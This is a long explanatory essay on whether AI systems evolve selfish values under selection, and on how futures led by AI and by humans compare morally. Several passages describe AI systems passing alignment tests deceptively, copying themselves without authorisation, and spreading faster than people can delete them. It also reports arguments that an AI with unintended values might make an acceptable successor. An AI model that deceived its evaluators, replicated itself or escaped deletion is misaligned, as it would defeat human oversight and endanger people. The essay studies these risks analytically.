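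Hendrycks's historical evidence has a similar gap. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess in the 2010s by playing against itself, could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but its moves were much harder to explain. Language models are harder still to understand. Developers have repeatedly given up transparency for ability, which would make selfish behaviour harder to notice. But this doesn't show that AI has become more selfish, since neither Deep Blue nor AlphaZero cared about people.

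Hendrycks expects kinship and reciprocity to make AI systems kind to each other but not to humans, who share little with them and would eventually have little to offer. So the parity argument may not be any stronger even if AI systems are products of natural selection as much as humans are.

He doubts that the result would be good even for the AI systems. Selection can trap creatures in arms races, such as sharper claws against thicker shells, that use up a lot of resources and leave neither side better off. He also thinks that a paperclip maximizer, the usual picture of the danger, would do badly among rivals that didn't share its goal, because it would put resources into paperclips that they could put into growth.

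### Breeders and markets

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks uses these broad conditions to show that AI will undergo natural selection, then draws conclusions that hold only if nobody guides the selection. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

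Domestication depends on people controlling reproduction. House cats are a doubtful case because most choose their own mates, and an animal that escapes and breeds freely has gone feral. By this test AI is domesticated, because people decide which systems to train, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich note that GPT-4 was not making slightly different copies of itself and letting them compete to become GPT-5. The distinction has become less clear since they wrote, because one Claude model has chosen training examples for another, though only in a trial that Chen and colleagues set up.

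A domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army that kept only its most lethal AI weapons would be breeding them in the same sense.

In an appendix, Hendrycks says he doesn't separate breeding from natural selection because he thinks breeders can seldom choose what they want. If a company prefers a cautious AI but sells a reckless one because a rival would sell one if it didn't, its choice reflects the competition more than its own wishes. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

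However, competition doesn't always put cautious companies at a disadvantage. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers want safe flights. Boudry and Friederich mention the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, which revealed serious security failures at the airline and led to legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. They think nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards. Hendrycks also reports that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95 percent in twenty years, and he wants AI to have a regulator like the one that approves new aircraft before they enter service.

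Air travel had advantages that AI may lack. Plane crashes are obvious, and the people most at risk are the customers. A chatbot that flatters its users may please the customers it harms, and when an AI cheats regulators, the harm falls mostly on people who never bought it. Airlines also learned a great deal from crashes, which wouldn't be possible with AI if humanity couldn't recover from the first serious failure.

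Boudry and Friederich concede that AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor, and that its makers understand it less well. But they don't think ignorance of how a system works inside makes selection blind, because breeders produced tame dogs without knowing anything about DNA. Ignorance still caused problems for potato breeders, who sometimes ended up with poisonous potatoes when a dormant gene became active again.

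### The Price equation

The Price equation helps to locate the disagreement. It describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next, and it contains no reference to biology. If copies are exact, it reads:

change in average z = cov(w, z) / average w

Here z is the trait and w is the number of copies each individual leaves. The covariance, cov(w, z), is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies.

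Suppose 50 of 100 AI systems comply with what people want, so their z is 1, and the other 50 don't, so their z is 0. Breeders who can recognise compliance make an average of 1.5 copies of each compliant system and 0.5 of each of the others, so w is 1.5 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. The average w is 1, the average z is 0.5, and the average of w × z is 0.75, because w × z is 1.5 for half the systems and 0 for the rest. The covariance is 0.75 − (1 × 0.5), or 0.25, so the share of systems that comply rises from 50 percent to 75 percent.

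If the market rewards breaking rules, the copying rates may reverse. If they do, the covariance between compliance and number of copies is −0.25, and the share of compliant systems falls to 25 percent. Breeders may also see only apparent compliance, which compliant and noncompliant systems show equally. Both kinds then leave the same number of copies, and the share of compliant systems stays the same.

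| What breeders reward | Copies of compliant / other systems | Compliance after one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real compliance, as with tame dogs | 1.5 / 0.5 | 75% | 96% |
| Rule-breaking, as Hendrycks fears | 0.5 / 1.5 | 25% | 4% |
| Apparent compliance | 1 / 1 | 50% | 50% |

Breeding for apparent compliance leaves deceptive systems in place but doesn't create them. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about an AI that understands how people select it and hides its selfishness. Such an AI must already be selfish, so the argument assumes the selfishness it was meant to explain. For selection to cause that selfishness, systems would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and correcting it. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

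A small advantage for rule-breakers might provide such a reason. Suppose training has already produced a few non-compliant systems, and that they perform well enough to attract a fraction g more copies than compliant ones. In each round, breeders catch a fraction d of them and discard those. Non-compliance then spreads if

(1 − d)(1 + g) > 1

If breeders catch 10 percent of non-compliant systems, non-compliance spreads once its advantage is more than about 11 percent. With an advantage of 20 percent, the non-compliant share would grow from half of all systems to 68 percent in ten rounds. Breeders could prevent this by catching more non-compliant systems or by reducing the advantage of non-compliance.

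Developers can also retrain the copies, which dog breeders could never do. The full equation has a second term for differences between copies and originals:

change in average z = cov(w, z) / average w + average of (w × Δz) / average w

Δz is the average difference between an individual and its copies. In the table's example of rule-breaking, the next generation has 25 compliant systems and 75 rule-breaking ones. If developers made a third of those 75 compliant, compliance would stay at 50 percent even though the market favored rule-breaking.

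### Selection by alignment tests

The table treats breeders as able to see compliance perfectly or not at all. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* covers the cases in between. Each simulated model is a collection of beliefs, and each belief has two numbers. One is how good the belief looks in an alignment test, and the other is how much good it really does. A deceptive belief looks good and does harm. If ρ is the correlation between the two numbers, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

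1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This is 25 percent if looks and value are unrelated, about 10 percent if ρ is 0.8, and zero if they match perfectly.

Models that did better in the test then left more copies. When ρ was zero, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from 25 percent to about 35 percent. The test had removed beliefs that looked bad, whether or not they did harm, so deceptive beliefs made up a larger share of those left. In another version, beliefs were benign, neutral or deceptive. A larger share of deceptive beliefs raised test scores, because they looked as good as benign beliefs and replaced neutral ones. When the three types were equally common, the surviving models did about as much harm as good.

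Stricter selection did not solve the problem. In the basic version, it made the population settle faster but left the deceptive share at around 20 percent. When beliefs could mutate, it produced much higher test scores, but the models' real value fell slightly.

Evaluators who gradually became better at telling real value from apparent value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points. The models' test scores also fell, which a company that sells its models on those scores would count as a loss. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered real value when it was the only change. Combining better evaluators, updated tests and mutation reduced deception by 8.7 points and raised real value, while test scores stayed about the same. The study did not test these measures in pairs, so one of the three may have been unnecessary. The percentages are not forecasts,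 because a real network is far more complicated than a list of beliefs with fixed values.

### Evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry discuss AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They think such systems may soon emerge from current trends and could be dangerous long before they matched human intelligence, since viruses and resistant bacteria do great harm with no intelligence.

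Müller and colleagues distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in open environments that nobody controls. Simple forms of breeding already exist. Promptbreeder improves the prompts for language models by varying them and keeping what works. AutoML-Zero started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered some central ideas of machine learning, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*.

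Boudry welcomes the distinction, which is close to the one he and Friederich drew between domestication and blind evolution. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat, but thinks it is further away than Müller and colleagues suggest.

*Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) argues that breeding can go wrong even while people control it. Breeders can judge a very complex AI only by its behaviour, so their tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. The Price equation shows why selection wouldn't remove such faults. If a fault appears once in a million uses, it hardly affects how often people copy the system, so its covariance with copying is close to zero however terrible it is. The comparison with dogs is also limited because, as the sceptics' site The NESS (2026) mentions, people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves. A more intelligent AI might understand what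 its breeders were looking for and pretend to have it, which no dog has done.

Müller and colleagues cite two recent studies as evidence of how soon AI might escape its breeders. In one, AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. In the other, they exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. Müller and colleagues accept that this isn't yet a result of evolution, but say it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. They are right that one obstacle has gone, but others remain, because selection can't act on identical copies. That is why most computer viruses spread without evolving.

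Müller and colleagues also compare the situation to the time before COVID-19. They grant that the virus had evolved in animals before it reached humans, whereas evolvable AI may be only at the first steps. But scientists knew how such a virus could reach people, and stricter rules could have made that harder. They conclude that governments should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. This is a good reason to adopt inexpensive safeguards early, but it isn't evidence of how near the danger is. Müller and colleagues base their view of that partly on their own intuition and Hendrycks's.

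### How domestication could end

AI systems would evolve outside human control if they copied themselves without permission, passed on their differences to later copies, competed for something scarce, such as computing time or money, and spread faster than people could remove them. Suppose a program makes 0.18 copies of itself a day, and people delete each copy after five days on average. Each copy then makes an average of 0.9 new copies, and the program dies out. If one variant goes unnoticed for seven days on average, each of its copies makes 1.26 new ones, and after ten generations there are about ten times as many copies as at the start. Deleting copies would then have selected the variant that was hardest to find, much as antibiotics select resistant bacteria.

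In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have measurable signs that an AI deployment is becoming too capable of evolving. They would examine the system around a model as well as the model itself. The average number of unauthorised copies each copy makes might be a useful measure, since anything above 1 means the program is spreading.

Domestication could also fail even if people approved every copy. This would happen if people could judge systems only by appearances, systems gained more from breaking rules than they lost by getting caught, and competition kept companies from giving them up. Companies would still choose among systems, but a preference for honest ones would have little effect on which spread. Hendrycks urges companies and countries to cooperate in reducing competition, because a few careful developers can't protect anyone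 if others outsell them with less carefully built systems.

AI systems might eventually do the breeding themselves. Boudry and Friederich expect that an AI clever enough to redesign itself would plan its own evolution rather than leave it to blind selection. There would then be less reason to expect its successors to be selfish the way animals are. Their values would depend on what the first AI breeder wanted, and that AI would have got its values from training.

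## Which future would be better, and by what standard

We can only judge the world an AI makes as worse by comparing it with another world, wherever the AI got its values. The human world so far is the easiest comparison to check, and its record is more mixed than people who make the parity argument usually allow.

### The record so far

According to UN statistics, people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, about ten for every person alive. Most are chickens, and most of those live in crowded sheds for about six weeks. Estimates of farmed fish killed range from about 80 billion to 170 billion a year. Roughly 900 species are known to have died out since 1500, and a 2019 international assessment estimated that about a million more were at risk.

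On the other hand, about half of all children used to die before growing up, and now fewer than one in twenty do. Two centuries ago most people lived in extreme poverty, and now about one in ten does. Nearly every country has outlawed slavery. People have also made music, mathematics and jokes, and most have had someone to love.

Whether the total is positive depends heavily on how much animals count. About 8 billion people and more than 25 billion chickens are alive at any time. Suppose, generously, that every person's life is good and, less generously, that every chicken's life is bad. The bad outweighs the good once a chicken's bad life counts for about a third as much as a person's good one. Including farmed fish would lower that threshold if they can suffer. The human world can be called a clear success if animals have no weight, but someone who gives them a great deal of weight may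 think humans have made the world worse.

Animals also suffered for hundreds of millions of years before there were people. A large female cod can lay several million eggs in a season, but in a stable population only about two of a pair's young live to breed. Nearly all the rest starve or get eaten, most within days. Nobody knows whether newly hatched cod feel anything. If they do, or if even a small share of the other animals that die young do, most of the suffering in Earth's history had nothing to do with humans.

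Wild animal suffering bears on the parity argument, because anyone who counts love and art as results of natural selection has to count starvation too. It also complicates the charge about lost species. Clearing a forest is a loss to wild animals as well as to us if most of them have lives worth living, but it may reduce suffering if most of them go hungry and die young.

We can infer little from this about what humans would do with far more wealth and knowledge. Even a future in which they survive could fall short of what is possible, so MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, urges people to improve such futures as well as prevent extinction or an AI takeover.

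### Soares's ranking

In 2022 Soares compared four futures and gave rough odds for how each would turn out. His scale ran from a "strong utopia", which achieves at least 95 percent of the value the future could have, to a "strong dystopia", which is about as bad as physics permits. He ranked an empty universe below the middling outcomes and above the dystopias.

| Future | What Soares expects |
|---|---|
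| Humans with superintelligent AI that does what they would ideally want | Strong utopia, almost certainly |
| Humans who never build superintelligence, if nobody else interferes | About an 82 percent chance of something at least as good as filling the reachable universe with good human lives |
| A randomly chosen evolved alien species with AI that serves it | Probably better than an empty universe, but far worse than humans on their own |
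| Superintelligent AI that people build but fail to align | Far worse than the aliens, most likely a universe with nothing of value in it |

Soares would welcome strange minds, so he ranks the futures by how much variety and happiness each would contain, not by how human it would look.

One reader objected that aligned AI ranks first by definition, since Soares defines it as AI aimed at what people would ideally want. Rob Bensinger, who helped him write the piece, largely accepted this for the top row but expected more disagreement about the bottom one. The definition matters in practice because developers could build AI that obeys people without meeting it. Such AI might still leave wild animals to suffer, treat digital minds as property or help its owners fight a war.

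Soares also thinks that humans who never built superintelligence would probably be overpowered eventually. He gives them a 50 percent chance of losing to evolved aliens, a 30 percent chance of losing to an AI that escaped its alien makers, and a 20 percent chance of keeping control. Multiplying that 20 percent by the 82 percent in the table gives about a 16 percent chance that unaided humans would both keep control and use it that well. This is why he wants people to build superintelligence eventually, although he expects disaster if they build it soon.

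The aliens in these estimates are far away. Soares argues that if intelligent life is common, expansionist species will spread until no unclaimed planets remain, so any species that evolves independently must appear early. Humans seem to have appeared fairly early. But if such species were very close, one would already have claimed Earth, so he guesses that the nearest are more than 100 million light-years away. Humans, or an AI that replaced them, might have all the stars within about 250 million light-years to themselves.

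### Evolved aliens as a middle case

The third row of the table is a more direct test of the parity argument than the fourth. Aliens, like humans, would be products of natural selection, so if blind selection usually led to good values, a random alien species should make about as good a world as we would. Soares doubts that it would. He leans towards choosing a modest amount of clumsily organised human fun over a universe run by an alien ant-queen. He thinks the aliens' universe would be worth having but would lose orders of magnitude of value, even by a standard that allows for value in strange minds. He expects species that are both conscious and sadistic to be fairly rare, but notes that humans show they can exist.

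He ranks AI below aliens because he expects an alien mind to have more in common with ours than an AI's would. An alien would come from a process broadly like human evolution, probably with a body to protect and rivals to deal with. But language models have learned from human writing, which no alien has done. The order of the bottom two rows therefore depends on whether shared origins or shared culture shapes values more, and we have no alien minds to test this on.

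Soares calls his odds off-the-cuff guesses, and he didn't base them on a model or data. The size of the gaps between the rows is therefore much less informative than his reasons for expecting them, one of which concerns consciousness.

### Whether anyone would be there

A mind is conscious if it has experiences, so that it can feel pain or pleasure rather than only react to damage or reward. On many moral views, a universe of brilliant but unconscious machines has the same worth as a universe of rocks. Soares thinks consciousness could be an accident of human evolution rather than something every intelligent mind needs.

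He illustrates this with an imaginary time machine. It performs a random series of actions, checks whether the universe has filled up with paperclips, and if not, resets time and tries another series. An observer in the run that finally succeeded would see factories spread from star to star and defences appear against anyone who interfered, as if a determined genius were behind it. But the machine does no thinking, so steering the future powerfully doesn't by itself require anyone to feel anything.

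A real AI could not reset time, and it would have to reason about the world. Soares's second illustration is closer to that case. In it, a voice in people's heads remarks "I sneezed" whenever they sneeze, and that remark is what matters morally. Dogs sneeze too, for the same ancestral reasons, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they have the inner remark, because the sneeze can be explained without it. Soares thinks people make this mistake about consciousness all the time. They see a creature flinch or solve a puzzle and assume that everything that accompanies the behavior in humans is also present in the creature.

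Soares gives odds of 1 to 2 or 1 to 3 that many advanced alien species are conscious, a probability of 25 to 33 percent. He also thinks there is about a one-in-four chance that his understanding of the subject contains huge mistakes. If we assume a 50 percent probability in that case, the overall probability rises to between 31 and 38 percent. He expects the AI that people are likely to build first to resemble us less than aliens would, so he would presumably give a lower probability that it is conscious.

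Matthew Barnett, who traced low estimates of an AI-run future to the stereotype of the paperclip maximizer, thinks consciousness is much more common. Many people believe that octopuses and humans are both conscious, but their last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in both lines, it can't be such a rare accident. Barnett adds that leading theories explain consciousness by the way a mind processes information. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a brain makes it available to many of its parts at once, which a computer could do too.

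The octopus is better evidence about aliens than about AI. Octopuses and humans both evolved as animals that had to find food and avoid injury with a single brain. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated Barnett, points out that such a brain has to learn and act at the same time, and pleasure and pain may be how it does both. In AI training, learning and acting can be separate, since the network usually computes its output without receiving the score as an input. Shah puts about a 20 percent chance on some explanation like this being right, though he calls the number very made-up.

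The octopus example also has a problem, because people judge that octopuses are conscious mainly from their behaviour, and Soares rejects that kind of inference. His sneeze example shows that the inference can fail, but not how often. AI consciousness therefore remains an open question, and someone who puts the chance at 5 percent will value an AI's future very differently from someone who puts it at 90 percent.

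### Good successors

Even if we were certain that an AI was conscious, that would not settle whether we should leave the future to it. In 2018 Christiano distinguished whether an AI's own welfare matters from whether it would do good things with the universe. It would be wrong to torment a conscious tyrant, but his ability to suffer is no reason to put him in charge. Christiano worries that compassionate people will confuse these questions, especially once companies can build AI that is very good at attracting sympathy.

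He calls an AI a good successor if handing it control would be a reasonable thing to do, and he makes this precise with a gamble. You can give the AI the world, or you can accept a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of building aligned AI. A good successor is one you would choose over the gamble. With extinction set at zero, the condition is

value of the successor's future > 0.9 × value of the future with aligned AI.

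This test is strict because a successor could make a world ten times better than today's and still fail if people with aligned AI would have made one twenty times better.

In 2018, Christiano guessed that unaligned AI would recover about 25 percent of the value people lost by failing to align it, though he thought more reflection might change his estimate to zero or to more than 90 percent. An average of 25 percent could mean that every unaligned AI would make a future a quarter as good as ours, so none would be a good successor. It could also mean that one in four would make a future as good as ours and the rest would make worthless ones. It would then be extremely useful to know which AIs are good successors, a question Christiano considered possibly the most important in moral philosophy at the time.

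He disagrees with the common feeling that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. People who feel this way think of AI as a child, but they could as easily think of it as a company. He imagines an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe and maximizing some odd variant of profit. Companies, like trained networks, come from human effort and contain plenty of human ideas, but few people would want one to take over the galaxy.

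Christiano proposes a thought experiment to show that some AI with other values might still be a good successor. We would simulate the Earth and let evolution run, restarting it as often as necessary, until an intelligent civilisation appeared. Shortly before it reached our level of technology, we would show it the real world and hand over control. Its members would live in a computer and might think a thousand times faster than we do, so they would be safer from ecological disasters and better able to keep up with any AI they built.

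If every civilisation in the universe did this, we would give our planet to simulated strangers, and strangers elsewhere would give theirs to simulated people like us. Christiano thinks everyone should prefer this trade to a 10 percent risk of extinction. He also finds the golden rule compelling here, in that perhaps we should give aliens a chance if we would want them to give us one in the same position.

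Selfish civilisations could spoil the arrangement by accepting control from others and never giving up their own. Christiano proposes watching the simulated people first and releasing them only if they would make the same offer to somebody else. If only a tenth of civilisations passed this test, the search would need about ten times as many simulations. The test could also give us a selfish reason to be generous, because we can't rule out that we are in a simulation ourselves, with somebody watching how we treat the people in ours.

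A commenter pointed out that the test is difficult because it needs simulations within simulations. To find out whether the simulated people would release others, we have to know how they would judge the people in their own simulation, who would be judging a further set, and so on. Each simulation has to be smaller than the one that contains it, so at some stage we would have to predict an alien society's choices without being able to simulate it. Christiano replied that we could show the simulated people fake results and see what they did. This seems workable if they don't suspect a trick, but a civilisation clever enough to inherit the world might suspect one.

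If wild animals suffer, rerunning evolution in a faithful simulation might also reproduce their suffering, and each restart would add more. Christiano suggests that a process that takes less computation and has a convincing but invented past might be enough, which could avoid some of this suffering.

The experiment is the purest form of the parity argument, since it uses natural selection itself rather than a training method that resembles it. But Christiano relies on people to examine the results and reject the bad ones, rather than trusting selection to produce a good one. Someone could accept the whole proposal and still think it reckless to hand the world to the first civilisation that evolved, or to the first AI that did well in training.

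Christiano would still prefer aligned AI to an AI that would probably be a good successor. People who keep control can think for another thousand years and then hand the universe to strange new minds if that seems right, but if they hand it over immediately and turn out to be wrong, they can't take it back. He adds that people will only get to build such AI once, so they won't be able to use experience to correct their hopes.

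Barnett rejects this argument about keeping options open. Everyone alive today will die and leave the world to people with other values, so he thinks the choice is only about who replaces us. He is right that waiting keeps an option open from your point of view only if you expect later humans to use it in a way you would approve of. But the argument works even if later humans aren't especially wise, as long as they are more likely to reconsider a mistake than an AI that is content with its values.

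### Barnett's case for neutrality

In 2024 Barnett asked what a total utilitarian should think about AI with unintended values. Total utilitarians want the universe to contain as much wellbeing as possible, no matter whose it is. Some measure wellbeing by pleasant experiences and others by satisfied preferences, but neither group has a basic reason to favour humans. Barnett concludes that by this standard the value of aligning AI is very uncertain and perhaps close to zero.

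An unaligned AI might be bad by a utilitarian standard if it were less likely to be conscious or to create other conscious beings. Barnett doubts both. An AI with a goal that looks pointless could still enjoy achieving it. Wanting a luxury watch is fairly arbitrary too, but a utilitarian still counts the pleasure it brings. He also expects training on human writing to give an AI preferences related to ours, even if they don't match.

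He thinks humans do so little to create happy beings that AIs could easily match them. Few people are total utilitarians, birth rates are falling, and people breed other conscious creatures mainly to eat them. Most people would rather preserve a wilderness than cover it with computers full of happy minds. With aligned AI at their service, they would probably spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Whether the machines that served them were conscious would depend on whether conscious or unconscious machines were cheaper to run, and that would be much the same whether humans or AIs were in charge.

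Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI safety, replied that Barnett was looking at the wrong source of value. People who set out to create as much wellbeing as possible can presumably get far more of it from each computer than arises by accident when people shop or machines work. The total would then depend mainly on how many resources go to people with that aim, who could matter enormously even as a small minority. Greenblatt imagines that 10 percent of wealth belongs to people who reflect on their values and want to do good on the largest scale, while the owners of the other 90 percent compete for status. The status-seekers might bid up the price of land on Earth and of the prettiest stars, leaving most of the universe's computing power cheap for the first group to buy.

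Barnett answered that pleasure is worth the same whatever the motive, so an AI that gives itself an intensely happy life adds as much to total happiness as an altruist who gives one to somebody else. Greenblatt agreed about the motive but thought selfish minds would create far fewer happy lives. There is a limit to how much ten billion selfish people can enjoy, whereas an altruist with a galaxy would fill it with happy lives. His reply works against selfish AIs only if they remain few, because selfish AIs that like to copy themselves could do the same.

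Greenblatt also expects thoughtful humans to end up with values closer to his own than AIs would. He thinks that even an AI trying to create good experiences might produce only a hundredth as much value by his standards from the same computer, because its idea of a good experience could differ from his. Forethought's doubts about whether people would agree after long reflection apply here too, so some of that hundredfold gap could also exist between him and other humans.

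Shah put the case for humans in a simple model. Imagine a million sets of values that fit human moral concepts, one of which is yours. People now hold 1,000 of them, including yours, and aligned AI gives each an equal share of the future. Your values get 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds some number S of the million, chosen at random. The chance that yours are among them is S/1,000,000, and if they are, they get a share of 1/S, so their expected share is

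(S / 1,000,000) × (1 / S) = 1 / 1,000,000.

You expect a thousand times more from the humans, whatever S is, because at least one of them is known to hold your values.

The model assumes that an AI is no more likely to arrive at your values than at any others. Barnett disputes this for utilitarianism, which he considers a fairly simple idea that many kinds of conscious mind might arrive at, just as many civilisations might think of building pyramids. If every civilisation arrived at it, utilitarians would have no advantage under human control. Shah thinks people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, which an AI may lack. Barnett replies that autistic people, who are often said to share others' emotions less, seem to him more likely than average to be utilitarians. That is an anecdote, and autistic people have human brains, so it is weak evidence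 about a mind that never had empathy.

Barnett also asked whether Shah worried as much about the next generation of humans, whose values may also differ from ours. Hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago, for example. Shah said he would be alarmed by descendants who found glory only in war and enslaving their enemies. But he expects to have more in common with future humans than with an unaligned AI, because they will share more of his background. As in the vector model, the disagreement is still about how much the values overlap. Barnett has good reason to say that nobody has measured this overlap, but less reason to guess that it favours neither side.

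### Who would suffer more

For people who care mainly about preventing suffering, a future with more minds in it isn't automatically better. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has compared futures under human-controlled and uncontrolled AI from this point of view. He thinks an uncontrolled AI might not end suffering even if it killed every animal on Earth, because it would probably create vast numbers of digital minds to run its projects, and some of them might suffer. The AI might also lack the sympathy that humans evolved partly through raising children.

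Humans would bring some of that sympathy with them, but they also want to create more life. They might fill other planets with wild animals, or run detailed simulations of history that include everyone's pain. Tomasik thinks it is unclear which future would contain more suffering.

Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor explain why an indifferent AI might cause suffering on an enormous scale. Pain evolved in many animals because it is good at steering behaviour. If it is the simplest way to steer a mind, a superintelligence might use it in its worker robots too, and would have no motive to spare them. One of Barnett's readers suggests that very clever minds might not need pain, since someone who can foresee the damage from touching a stove doesn't have to get burned, but thinks fear and stress could remain useful to them.

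Both possibilities depend on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If suffering requires a rich idea of oneself, the robots may feel nothing, and human-made animals and simulated people would be the larger worry. If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI that runs trillions of them could do far more harm than people who at least try to check whether their programs suffer.

### An illustrative calculation

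These disagreements can go into one formula. Let s be the share of its resources that a future spends on whatever a moral view values, such as happy lives, and let p be the chance that the minds it creates are conscious. If lives without consciousness are worthless, and a future that spent everything on happy conscious lives would score 100, the expected worth of a future is

W = 100 × s × p.

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula behaves, and they aren't estimates.

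| Case | Human-led: s, p | Worth | AI with unintended values: s, p | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans care more | 10%, 90% | 9 | 1%, 50% | 0.5 |
| Both care equally | 10%, 90% | 9 | 10%, 50% | 5 |
| The AI cares twice as much | 10%, 90% | 9 | 20%, 50% | 10 |
| Humans spend nearly everything on themselves | 1%, 90% | 0.9 | 5%, 50% | 2.5 |
| The AI cares but is probably not conscious | 10%, 90% | 9 | 20%, 5% | 1 |

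The AI's future is better if the share it spends on good things, multiplied by its chance of being conscious, is larger than the same product for humans. If that chance is 90 percent for humans and 50 percent for the AI, the AI's share must be more than 1.8 times as large. In Shah's model, humans spend a thousand times more on your values than the AI does, and no plausible difference in the chance of consciousness could make up for that. Doubts about consciousness determine which future is better only if the shares are fairly close or the AI's chance of being conscious is very small.

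The human future also scores far below 100 in every row. *p utopia is more important than p doom and this could have* argues on these grounds that a future run on ordinary human values adds very little to the expected value of the future, compared with one that people deliberately optimise for welfare. A critic replied that superintelligence aligned with normal human values would be a big win. The reply is reasonable on any view under which a common-sense utopia is nearly as good as possible, but not on the "fussy" views that multiply value by the number of galaxies.

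Barnett would object that the table ignores the pleasure people and AIs get from ordinary consumption. Let k be the worth of a unit of ordinary consumption as a fraction of the worth of a unit spent on deliberately creating good lives. Then

W = 100 × p × [s + k × (1 − s)].

If k is 0.01, as Greenblatt's argument suggests it might be, the scores in the first row of the table change only to 9.8 for humans and 1.0 for the AI. If k is 1, meaning that an ordinary consumer's pleasure is worth as much as anything an altruist could make, the scores are 90 and 50. The share then no longer matters, and the AI scores lower only because it may not be conscious. If it also fitted twice as many equally happy minds into the same resources, it would score 100, which is higher than the humans' 90. Much of the disagreement between Barnett and Greenblatt is therefore about k, which might depend on facts about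 minds that nobody yet knows.

Suffering can reverse the ranking even when humans care more than the AI does. Suppose 10 percent of resources in the human-led future go to good lives and 1 percent to lives of suffering, while in the AI's future the shares are 1 percent and 0.2 percent. If each unit of suffering cancels one unit of happiness, the scores are 8.1 and 0.4. If it cancels 20, the scores are −9 and −1.5, and the AI's future is less bad because it contains fewer minds of either kind. The ranking switches when suffering counts about 10.6 times as much as happiness. An AI that built its workforce out of minds in pain would do badly at any weight.

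### People now alive

The table covers only minds that might exist later. It leaves out the eight billion people alive today, which most people would consider a serious omission.

In the third row, the AI's future is worth 10 and the human-led one 9. These values change if taking over gives the AI a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, which is close to Christiano's estimate of the chance that a takeover would kill billions. If L is the extra weight we put on the survival of people now alive, the AI's future is then worth 10 − 0.5L, which is less than 9 when L is more than 2. A total utilitarian who considers eight billion lives negligible compared with a future across the galaxies would set L close to zero. Someone who thinks killing people is wrong, beyond the value it subtracts from the total, would set L much higher or refuse to include it in the sum.

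In another forum discussion, about whether a superintelligence could be right to replace us, one participant defended the second attitude with the example of European colonists in the Americas. The colonists could have argued that their farms would support many more people, in greater comfort, than the hunting grounds they took. Far more people do live there today. If a larger and happier future population could justify killing the present one, it would have justified killing the people who already lived there. The example shows that most of us don't think benefits to future people can justify a massacre, though it doesn't show that future people are worthless.

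Barnett finds concern for the human species much less convincing than concern for people now alive. Someone who cares above all about the species might delay a cure for ageing by a century to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, even though billions of people would die as a result. He considers this a prejudice in favour of our own kind that puts an abstract category ahead of actual people. A person could still value the continuation of languages, families and traditions without thinking it justifies every sacrifice.

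Caring about people now alive doesn't always favour caution. Everyone now living will die within about a century unless medicine changes dramatically, and advanced AI might bring that change. Barnett cites a model by the economist Chad Jones of how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits of AI. In a simplified version, suppose life at today's income is worth 6 units and AI would multiply incomes by 20. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing (logarithmic utility), life would then be worth 6 + ln 20, or about 9. A gamble with a chance δ of killing everyone is worth taking if

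(1 − δ) × 9 > 6,

so people should accept any risk below one in three.

If extra income matters less and less, so that life could never be worth more than 7 however rich people became, the acceptable risk falls to about one in seven. If people instead lived twice as long at today's income, life would be worth 12 and the acceptable risk would rise to one half. Jones likewise finds that the result depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer and on whether AI would extend their lives.

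This calculation compares building AI with not building it. Among AI systems that could bring the same wealth and medicine, people now alive still have good reason to prefer one that aims to keep them alive. Barnett therefore supports work on alignment, although he thinks it may make no difference to a total utilitarian. He is much less sympathetic to pausing AI, because some people would die waiting for the medicine it could bring.
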